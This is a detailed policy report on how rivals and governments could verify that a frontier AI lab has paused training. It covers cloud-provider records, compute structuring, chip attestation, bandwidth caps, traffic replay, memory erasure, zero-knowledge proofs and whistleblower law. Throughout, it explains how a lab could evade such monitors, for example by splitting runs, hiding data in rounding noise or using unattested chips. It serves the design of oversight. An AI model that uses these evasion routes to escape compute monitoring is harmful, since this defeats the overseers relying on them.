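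Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that all three also compete with Anthropic, have invested in it and buy its products. Anthropic owes each of them a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the amounts from the November version of Anthropic's stock market prospectus: $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033.

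These contracts make up only 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. SpaceX, the parent of another competitor, will supply up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) also names two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, as suppliers. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a six-year contract with Volta, a newcomer. Anthropic is also setting up its own data centres in buildings that partners will provide and manage.

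A rival that heard from every one of these suppliers except Volta, the smallest, could not rule out a secret run. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), citing the news site The Information, puts 11 months of Anthropic's deals at about $517 billion for 14.8 gigawatts. At that average price, Volta's $10 billion would buy nearly 290 megawatts, about twice what the example run needs with cooling. This is a rough figure because the contracts differ in length.

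### What a provider can see

The main proposal for using cloud companies as verifiers is *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024). They interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of several to learn what the companies already record.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Could the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
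| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, by altering the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Yes, in the same way |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Providers normally cannot inspect these |

Billing records set an upper limit on what a customer can have done:

maximum computing ≈ chips reserved × peak speed × time × utilisation

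For Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, this comes to about 7.4 × 10^27 FLOP every three months at 40% utilisation, enough for seven of the example runs, so a frontier lab's bills rule out very little. Bills are more useful for small accounts, since a customer with 1,000 H100-equivalents could do only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time.

The layout of the network is more revealing. Pre-training needs tens of thousands of chips that can exchange data quickly, whereas a service that answers users can run on many small, separate groups. A provider might be able to certify that a lab never linked more than 5,000 chips during its pause, which would disclose little about the lab's methods. But a lab still doing large post-training runs would not qualify for such a certificate.

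Providers can probably also recognise large training runs from power and chip readings, much as the classifiers described earlier do. But Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

Whether a provider could lawfully pass any of this to a rival depends mainly on its contract with the lab. The privacy policies that Heim and colleagues read let providers share records for purposes such as preventing fraud or obeying an enforceable government request, neither of which covers a report to a customer's competitor. Data protection law is probably a smaller obstacle, because rules such as the EU's GDPR protect individuals and restrict data about companies less. Competition law may be more of a problem than data protection law, because regulators are wary of rivals exchanging details of their capacity and plans. A lab could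 remove most of the contractual problem by agreeing in writing to let the provider share a narrow statement, and limit the competition problem by having the provider give the details only to an auditor.

### Providers as record keepers and verifiers

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. To verify a customer, a provider would confirm the customer's identity, ask what the chips were for and compare the answer with the technical readings. It would investigate unclear cases and report violations to a regulator. Rival labs have no part in the scheme, so a paused lab would have to arrange for the findings to reach them.

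The proposal built on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. The order called for US cloud companies to check the identities of foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these duties to American customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on large training runs. The EU's AI Act places its duties for large models on their developers rather than on cloud suppliers. Providers could still share information voluntarily, but *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes this kind of reporting as only partly implemented.

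### A supplier that is also a competitor

According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs that could inform their own strategies. Asking those suppliers to classify Anthropic's work in detail would increase that risk.

Rivals have a different worry, that a supplier might cover for the lab. Google competes with Anthropic and could benefit from exposing a secret run, so rivals would have some reason to believe Google if it reported that there was none. But Google also has a stake in Anthropic that would probably lose value in a scandal. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the main holders of its non-voting shares as "strategic business partners". They would share in such a loss but have no vote on how Anthropic behaves.

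Anthropic owes the minimum payments in its contracts in any case, so a supplier that reported it would not lose them merely because Anthropic was angry. But Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it. An unauthorised disclosure might count as such a breach, so Amazon would want Anthropic's consent, or a legal duty to report, before reporting anything.

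Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival sees a 20% chance that a lab is secretly training a frontier model, and the lab's provider then states that it is not. If the provider would always say this for an honest lab, and would still say it half the time when it knew of a secret run, the statement would lower the rival's suspicion to 11%. If legal penalties and an outside auditor cut the chance of a false statement from 50% to 10%, suspicion would fall to about 2.4%. The provider's access to the facts matters as much as its honesty, because a provider that does not know what its customer is running could make a false statement in good faith.

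Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use their own companies' data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to this internal use, so that a company could not avoid them by having no outside supplier. However, the company under suspicion would then be reporting on itself.

### A run split across several providers

A lab might also divide a training run so that no single provider sees all of it. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a large bank transaction to avoid a reporting limit. The lab could train for a while with one provider and then move the partly trained model to another. It could also train copies of the model with several providers at once, exchanging updates between the copies, or disguise each piece as other work.

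To detect a training run split into smaller jobs, Seferis and Fist would have providers look for jobs much smaller than a whole run. If the law required labs to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, providers would flag any job above 10^24 FLOP as possible training. A central body would then add up each customer's flagged jobs. It would combine jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged enough data.

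The central body would also check how fast the customer was computing. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit so low that a frontier run would take at least three or four years. For the example run, a three-year limit is about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or 13,000 H100-equivalents. A customer who moved a faster run from one provider to the next would still exceed this limit.

Their argument depends on five conditions:

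- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
- The providers can record the relevant measurements without reading customers' data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with one another or with a central body.
- The lab wants to finish within about 18 months.

The condition about the number of providers already looks doubtful, because Anthropic alone has at least seven suppliers. Seferis and Fist think the exact number is unimportant, but each additional provider also has to cooperate.

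The method would also flag a frontier lab almost all the time. At 40% utilisation, Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could do 10^24 FLOP in about 18 minutes. The method is therefore better for finding customers nobody suspects, such as a shell company renting chips on a lab's behalf, but the provider would have to find out who is behind the shell company.

Seferis and Fist accept that they could miss a run if the sites exchanged almost no data. In experiments they cite, developers reduced communication about 500-fold, but used only four servers with eight chips each. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised once every 38 minutes, and that developers could lengthen the interval. If the example model synchronised as often, at two bytes per parameter, each site would send at least 8 terabytes each time, an average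 of 28 gigabits per second, unless the lab compressed the updates.

That is a large, regular flow of data, but an honest lab may also have reasons to move a lot of data. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among chips from different cloud companies. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that determined developers could easily evade internet traffic monitoring, and rates chip tracking and whistleblower programmes among the most effective measures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

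A verifier that knows which lab it is checking could add up everything the lab runs at every supplier that looks like training, and treat the total as one run until the lab explained it. This would avoid relying on traffic. The lab would then gain nothing by splitting the work, unless it disguised the pieces or used a supplier that did not report. However, the lab would have to account for many innocent experiments.

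### How a chip can sign a report

All these records depend on the provider's honesty. Attestation reduces that dependence by using a cryptographic signature from the hardware. It works in four steps.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but only the chip can produce them.
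2. When the machine starts, it calculates a digital fingerprint of each important piece of software before running it, and stores the fingerprints in protected memory. Any change to the software produces a different fingerprint.
3. The verifier sends a random number. The chip puts this number and the fingerprints into a report and signs it. Because the number is new each time, the lab cannot send an old report.
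4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell confidential-computing products that use this process. The products also encrypt data while the processor is working on it, so the cloud provider cannot read it. On a typical AI server, the central processor attests to the software that a customer's virtual machine started with, while the GPU attests to its own identity, firmware and security settings. Neither reports how many operations the GPU did or whether it was training a model. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some of these products.

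A valid report shows that approved software was running on one chip. If that software can only run finished models, the report is good evidence that the chip was not being used for training at that time. But if the software is a general programming environment, the lab could use it for training without changing the software's fingerprint.

To show that nothing else ran, the lab needs reports from every one of its chips, covering all of their working hours. The example run needs only 13% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, so even if 87% of the chips sent perfect reports, the lab could do the run on the rest. If every chip reported for 21 hours a day, the other three hours would provide nearly as much capacity as that 13%. A verifier therefore needs the kind of chip register described earlier, and has to treat a chip that sends no report as a possible violation until someone explains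 why.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious proposal would add hardware designed for verification. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study for the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a small "guarantee processor" attached to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that would show any tampering. The processor would monitor the chip's work, check it against agreed rules, and report to the verifier whether the chip had complied, without revealing the lab's code or data.

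In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so the verifier would not need to trust the chip's own report of what it ran. Groups of these processors could count the operations in a training run spread across many chips. They could also enforce a promise, for example by blocking large training runs until January. Enforcement needs a stronger enclosure that permanently disables the chip if someone tries to break in. The parties would agree in advance on who must approve any change to the rules.

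In April 2025 this was a research plan, and the enclosure, the processor and the software for checking rules still had to be developed. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but their estimates suggest that building it into new AI chips would take much longer. Manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and the older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, the new chips would replace the old ones between about September 2030 and late 2034.

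A lab could get some of the benefits sooner by adding the hardware to existing chips, perhaps by replacing the network card. But an added part would be easier to disconnect, so the enclosure would have to cover the chip as well. New firmware would be quicker still, but it would rely on whatever security the chips already have.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, or 20% if senior leaders strongly supported the system. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.86 billion, according to Sean, so an increase of 1–2% would add roughly $100–200 million a quarter.

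The hardest problem may be deciding who should make the hardware. If an American company made it, a Chinese lab might fear a hidden function for spying on its work or shutting down its chips. A Chinese verifier checking an American lab would instead fear that the manufacturer had left a flaw that let the lab break the rules unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne propose an open design that both sides can inspect, but inspectors would also have to confirm that the finished chips matched the design and that nobody had diverted any before the guarantee processor was installed.

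American labs could face a similar dispute with one another. Anthropic uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, which compete with OpenAI and have invested in Anthropic. If those chips attested to what Anthropic ran, OpenAI would have to trust keys issued by Google and Amazon. Network taps would avoid this problem because they record the traffic between chips and do not need the chips to sign anything.

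## Checking that a data centre only runs finished models

In 2026 several groups worked on ways to confirm from the traffic on a data centre's cables that it runs finished models and trains nothing. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) calls this inference-only verification and defines it as establishing that monitored chips only run inference on permitted models. This would let a lab that had paused training keep serving its users while rivals checked that it had not resumed. The main designs come from Amodo Design (a hardware engineering firm), Lucid Computing and academic researchers.

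### Limiting traffic between racks

Each rack in a large data centre connects to a backend network, which links the racks to one another, and a frontend network, which carries users' requests in and answers out. When the racks combine their results after a training step, each has to send a set of corrections to the model's weights that is about as large as the model itself. In inference, one rack can usually hold the whole model, and most of the data entering and leaving the rack is text.

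*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates from Google's use of AI that an average rack receives about 20 kilobytes of text a second. The cables between racks can carry around 400 gigabytes a second, 20 million times as much. A verifier could therefore have the lab unplug the backend network and cap the frontend network at a speed sufficient for text.

Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes a second for each rack and the model has a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, sending one full update takes

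10^12 bytes / 10^7 bytes per second = 10^5 seconds ≈ 28 hours

A training step for such a model normally takes perhaps ten seconds, so ordinary training would be about 10,000 times slower. The table shows how the slowdown varies with the cap.

| Speed limit per rack | Time to send the update |
|---|---|
| 400 GB/s (no cap) | 2.5 seconds |
| 125 MB/s | 2.2 hours |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours |
| 100 KB/s | 116 days |

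The bandwidth cap has to allow for the heaviest legitimate use. Lucid Computing calculates that a fully loaded rack needs up to 6 megabytes a second for text and 30–60 for image-heavy work, so it recommends a cap of 125 megabytes a second.

### Why estimates of the slowdown differ

Lucid Computing's design adds two restrictions beyond the cap. The lab divides its machines into "pods", each just large enough to run a current frontier model, and a router sends every request to a pod chosen at random. Pods cannot contact one another directly, and inspectors check that nobody has added other connections, such as wireless links.

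Under these conditions, the company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's would take at least 350 times as long, or 350 times as many chips. Its central estimates are 1,000 to 10,000 times. The model is the one from the example run in the first section, with 60 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token.

The slowdown is so large because the model does not fit in one pod. Training has to store several numbers for every parameter, which Lucid Computing puts at 480 terabytes in total. A pod is one 72-chip rack with 30.5 terabytes of fast memory, so the model would occupy 16 pods. Every token's intermediate results would have to pass through all 16 and back again, crossing between pods 30 times. The estimate is

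slowdown ≥ (tokens per second × crossings per token × bytes per crossing) / (share of pods that can use the data × cap)

An unrestricted pod would process 12,000 tokens a second, and each crossing would carry about 8,000 bytes after compression. Because the router picks pods at random, only one delivery in 16 would reach a pod that could use it. A cap of 125 million bytes a second would therefore slow training about 370-fold. Lucid Computing gives a lower limit of 350-fold for a slightly different training method.

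An AI research tool running on Anthropic's Claude calculated this estimate, and nobody has tested it. The calculations use the same generous chip speed as the company's power figures. Halving that speed halves the slowdown to a factor of about 185, although the restricted run would take just as long. The random routing matters even more, because the slowdown might be only a factor of 25 if the lab could choose which pods shared a router. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to assign the pods and reshuffle them regularly.

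The estimated slowdown is much lower, about tenfold, if each rack trains its own copy of a trillion-parameter model, like the scattered sites described earlier. The developers of Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. With the same compression, one update for a trillion parameters at four bytes each would be about 27 gigabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, each rack would spend 46 minutes sending it after every five minutes of computing.

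The two estimates differ mainly because they assume models of different sizes. A trillion-parameter model fits in one rack, so the racks can work separately for long periods, whereas the parts of a 60-trillion-parameter model have to communicate for every token. With Lucid Computing's looser cap, the 27-gigabyte update would take under four minutes to send, and training the smaller model would take less than twice as long as usual. The company puts today's frontier models at 6 trillion parameters, with 400 billion active. Two pods are enough to hold a model of that size, so the formula gives a slowdown by a factor of about 24.

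A bandwidth cap is therefore good evidence that a site is not training a model much larger than today's. It is much weaker evidence that the site is not training a frontier model, since a lab could build a more capable model of the same size with better methods and data. The tenfold figure may still be too pessimistic. Covenant-72B's developers combined only 20 copies, while a frontier data centre would need thousands, and they did not compare the result with the same model trained conventionally.

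### Recording the traffic and replaying a sample

A cap restricts how much data leaves a rack, but not what the data is. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that would let a verifier check the content as well.

1. Network taps copy everything that enters or leaves the data centre.
2. A processor turns each group of data packets into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
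3. The lab keeps the original data.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the lab delivers the matching data to a secure replay facility.
5. The facility confirms that the data matches the hashes, runs the declared model on the same input and compares the answers.

Passive splitters in the optical fibre give the lab and the verifier each a copy of the signal, so they do not have to agree on a trusted chip for the gateway. The lab can check that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can check that the lab has not altered them.

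Replaying a small sample is enough to catch widespread cheating. If the verifier replays one output in 1,000, chosen at random, the chance that all of *n* false outputs escape is

0.999^n

| False outputs | Chance that none is replayed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

The lab must commit to the hashes before it learns which outputs the verifier will choose. The verifier can fix the number of replays in advance, however much traffic there is. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

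A replayed answer does not always match the original exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, and with existing methods a lab could hide about 0.1 bits of information per token in them. In the worst case, a busy cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A cap of 10 megabytes a second on each rack alone would let through more than 5,000 times as much.

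Labs can close most of this gap by making inference fully repeatable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that does this for a frontier model and reports little loss of speed. Thinking Machines, an American lab, reports a loss of about 5%.

The gateway stops results from leaving, but the lab could still train inside the monitored site. If it kept the new weights there until the monitoring ended, no tap would have recorded them. A six-week pause therefore has to end with inspecting or erasing the site's memory. The design also depends on the gateway being the only way out. Ensuring this requires physical monitoring, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

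### Deciding which models count as finished

Replay shows that an answer came from the declared model, but the verifier also needs to know that the lab did not train that model during the pause. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes that labs give an independent body a cryptographic commitment to every saved version of a model, which would fix the contents without revealing them. Labs would then be allowed to run only approved models, even for internal use. If the approved list closed on the day the pause began, any newer model would fail the replay.

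Most proposals would also require approval of the inference software, because otherwise someone would have to read unfamiliar code and decide whether it was secretly training a model. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that a lab might construct a false declaration that reproduces the recorded results when replayed. The verifier therefore needs extra rules to exclude such declarations, for example that any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history. It is unclear which set of rules would be enough.

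### Protecting the lab's secrets

The replay facility needs the lab's weights, its software and real conversations with its users. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, describes three ways to keep these confidential. The lab could repeat the work on its own machines inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could repeat it inside an enclosure that the lab controls. The lab could also supply a mathematical proof instead of replaying the work.

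Physical isolation protects large secrets better than small ones. If a replay facility leaked 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak out, but a two-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 16 seconds. For a lab whose competitors are also its verifiers, that description might be worth nearly as much as the model's weights. Lucid Computing's design has an advantage here because the verifier measures only how much data passes and never needs to read it.

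### Limits that training cannot fit inside

The verifier could avoid the problem of secrecy by checking only the size of each task. Reuter and colleagues, in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), call a workload compartmentalized if the lab can divide it into separate tasks that all stay within three limits:

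- a maximum amount of input;
- a maximum amount of output;
- a maximum amount of computing.

Every task starts from the same frozen copy of the model and software. The lab has to show that it can reproduce each output from that copy and the recorded input alone, without exceeding the limits.

Inference fits easily, since even a very long request of a million tokens contains only about 2 megabytes of text. Training on a trillion tokens would need a million times as much input and, by the formula in the first section, about three million times as much computing. That would still be a small run by current standards, since the example run uses 40 trillion tokens.

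If a lab divided training into steps as small as a normal request, it would have to feed the updated training state back in as input at each step, because each step depends on the one before. For a model with a few trillion parameters, that state is 10–20 terabytes, so the lab would have to compress it by a factor of 5 to 10 million to fit it into a 2-megabyte request.

The paper argues that a frontier training run could not pass the test, even if the lab designed a training method to defeat it. Small adjustments to an existing model are harder to rule out, because some kinds of fine-tuning change only a small added component, so the lab would have far less data to carry from one step to the next. The test therefore seems better suited to checking for pre-training than for every kind of post-training.

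### Erasing the memory

Periodic erasure would limit how much a hidden run could build up inside a rack, but it is hard to show that nothing has survived. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports tests of a method called proof of secure erasure. The verifier sends a starting number, from which the machine calculates enough data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations, which the machine must return within about a millisecond. A machine that had kept something else in that space would have to recalculate the missing data, which would take too long.

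Amodo Design tried the full procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and erased an attached disk and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of memory. It then measured how fast a server with NVIDIA H200 chips could calculate the filling data. Scaling up that result, it estimated that erasing the working memory of a unit of the newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. This is a corrected figure, because the company left out part of a security requirement when it first published its results.

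Erasing the disks as well would take about 24 hours. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but slowed to an average of about 160, so filling one terabyte took over an hour and a half. The GB200 estimate assumes writing 15 terabytes one after another. Writing to several disks at once could be much faster, and the lab could instead keep its disks outside the monitored racks.

A 43-minute erasure once a day would take up about 3% of a rack's working time. If incoming data were capped at 10 megabytes a second, a rack could take in up to 860 gigabytes between erasures, which is nearly a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second would reduce that to less than 9 gigabytes, so daily erasure is much more useful with a tight cap. After each erasure, the lab would reload an approved model through a separate fast connection.

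### Proving an answer without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a lab show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. The lab first publishes a commitment to the weights. It can then produce a proof for any answer, which a verifier can check on an ordinary computer.

The usual objection has been that proofs take too much computing. In an experiment with very small models, proving that a model had produced one token took more than a million times as long as producing it. But a lab would not have to prove every token. If it reserved 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it could prove one token in a billion, and the verifier could choose which one after the lab had committed to its output. A lab that reported false tokens could expect to be caught after roughly a billion of them, or about 4 gigabytes of text.

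This calculation may be too optimistic. For each token, a model also produces intermediate data that it needs for later tokens, about 30 kilobytes in one current model. If that data could leave the rack too, a billion false tokens could carry 30 terabytes, more than the training state of a trillion-parameter model. A proof for a single token may also have to cover all the text before it, which could multiply the computation required by another 10,000 in a long conversation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey of these systems, reports that newer ones avoid this by proving a whole generated sequence at once.

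The million-fold figure is now out of date for large models. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 17 seconds.

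If proving an answer takes 94 times as much computing as generating it, a lab could prove one answer in 94,000 by reserving 0.1% of its computing. A lab that gave 94,000 false answers of 1,024 tokens each would have a 37% chance of escaping detection, but those answers would hold less than 400 megabytes of text, which is too little to carry the weights of a frontier model.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. If Anthropic were paused under such rules, its rivals would want to examine the software, because Anthropic wrote it. They can do so because Anthropic has released the code, along with two independent programs for checking the proofs. The team has proved mathematically that the protocol is secure, but it does not promise that the written design, the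 proved version and the working code match in every detail.

A more basic limit is that these proofs do not show what all of a lab's chips are doing. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which describes a system for commercial AI services, explains that its proof shows that the lab has a valid record of the computation, not which chip did the work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which tests proofs on models of up to 70 billion parameters, similarly warns that proving a replay is not evidence that the original computation took place. A lab could produce valid proofs for every output it sent to users while training a new model on other chips. Zero-knowledge proofs can replace the replay facility, but the verifier still needs taps to know that it has seen all the outputs.

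### Reinforcement learning is the hardest case

Reinforcement learning is difficult for all of these methods, as it is for telemetry, because most of its computing can be inference. The lab could use chips outside the monitored sites for the much smaller part that changes the weights. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that the current prototypes would probably do little to slow such a run. The paper sets three targets and considers meeting any one of them sufficient against today's training methods.

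| Check | Target | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for computing or memory | Declared inference explains more than 95% | No robust demonstration |
| Erasing memory | Every few minutes | One erasure takes about 43 minutes, without disks |
| Replaying outputs | Hidden information below 0.01% of output | About 0.5–1% |

For the accounting check, the verifier would rerun some of the declared work to see how much computing it needs, then compare the total with what the site's chips could do. The target of explaining 95% of that capacity is based on the assumption that a cheating developer might already have about 5% of its chips at secret sites. For Anthropic at the end of 2025, the unexplained 5% would still be about 60,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish the example run in eight months.

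The author spent about a week on the question and has since become more optimistic, and now expects developers to prototype some of these measures within months. The accounting and replay targets seem the most achievable. Meeting a target might give only about a year of protection before developers found training methods that needed less communication, or perhaps a shorter time if AI systems did much of the research.

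### What exists now

Most of this work is still at an early stage.

| Method | Built or tested | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | Standard network equipment | A test of Lucid Computing's full design |
| Taps and replay | Software simulation of the gateway; a pilot under construction | A working gateway and proof that there is no other way out |
| Compartmentalization | Definitions and protocols | A trial at a data centre |
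| Memory erasure | Raspberry Pi demonstration and speed tests on one server | A full rack, including its disks |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Working code for a 400-billion-parameter model | A way to show that nothing else ran |

According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo Design's replay pilot is combining network taps with a method for comparing replayed answers on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing has equipped racks of H100 servers as a test site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. These results could eventually give rivals the detection rates they need, at least for the ways of cheating that the team tries.

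*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Commercial products already provide the basic technology for 15 of them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the data centre. A frontier lab has fewer powers than a state, but it has the same control over its own machines and employs some of the world's best engineers.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a non-expert, concludes that verification tools are not ready to use. If a treaty paused training today, governments would probably have to shut data centres down and check them with inspectors and satellites. Inference-only verification would later allow the data centres to reopen.

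### Whether to start with inference

*AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), released by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, recommends developing inference-only verification first and verified training later. In the second stage, labs could train again within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP, and a verifier would check that they kept to them. This order makes technical sense because a verifier can compare inference with a fixed list of finished models, whereas training changes the model at every step and depends on data and methods that labs guard closely.

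On 1 December Lui warned against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into inference-only checks. Lui does not consider them useless or propose going straight to training verification, which is arguably harder. But verifying training would allow some training to continue, which an inference-only rule would forbid.

The pauses of 2026 support Lui's caution. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept some training or research going, so neither could have put all its chips under an inference-only rule. If OpenAI had put only its inference chips under the rule, about half of its fleet would have remained free for training, enough for five training runs of the example's size at once. To leave too few chips to finish even one such run in three months, it would have had to restrict more than 90% of its fleet to inference, which few labs would accept for a voluntary delay.

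Some of the mathematics for verified training already exists. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes systems that prove each training step used the declared data and weights, then combine those proofs into one certificate for the whole run. If a lab is allowed some post-training, such a certificate could show that it stayed within its limits. The survey describes fine-tuning as the natural place to start, because most of the model stays fixed.

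The AI Futures Project has since proposed a simpler first step. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. For a lab that has stopped only some of its training, this works better than an inference-only rule. But until the technical checks are ready, the auditors would have to rely heavily on the lab's records and on the employees who can explain them.

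## Whistleblowers and California's SB 53

Some of a lab's employees would know about a secret training run without measuring anything, because they would have to start it, monitor it and fix it when it failed. They would know even if the run were at a site the lab had left off its list. The law affects how safely they could report it and to whom.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a lab cannot avoid the threshold by calling a large run an update to an old model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the full text.

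The main protections go to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a harmful theft of model weights or a loss of control that injures someone. They may report either of two things:

- that the company has violated the law's transparency rules;
- that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

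A covered employee can report this to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Its officers and directors see these reports at least once a quarter, except for anyone a report accuses. During a six-week pause, the employee might get one update, and the board might not see the report until the pause was over.

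An employee who suffers retaliation for whistleblowing can sue. Once the employee shows that the whistleblowing contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits SB 53 with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights. But late amendments reduced the group of employees it protects and weakened the safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

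### An engineer who sees a run continue

Suppose an engineer on the pre-training team sees a large run continue after the lab has announced a pause. The engineer is probably not a covered employee under SB 53, because the job is to train models, not manage safety risks. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves intact, still protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. But the engineer may have no violation to report, because breaking a voluntary promise is not normally illegal.

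SB 53 may make it illegal for a lab to falsely claim that it has paused training. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training to improve its security and alignment, and a court could well regard that as a statement about managing catastrophic risk. The rule probably would not cover a false claim that a lab had paused to save money.

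A lab could write its pause into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. Failing to follow that framework is itself a violation, so any engineer who saw the training run continue would have something definite to report. An honest lab would give up very little by doing this.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of only up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The attorney general must also learn of the violation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. Anyone can notice a document missing from a website, but exposing a hidden training run would probably require an insider.

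Federal securities law gives the engineer a stronger case if the lab is a listed company, as Anthropic now is. The false statement must concern something a reasonable investor would consider important, and the jump in Anthropic's share price on the day it announced the delay could help show that investors cared. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud, whatever their job. The Supreme Court has extended this protection to employees of those companies' contractors, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*.

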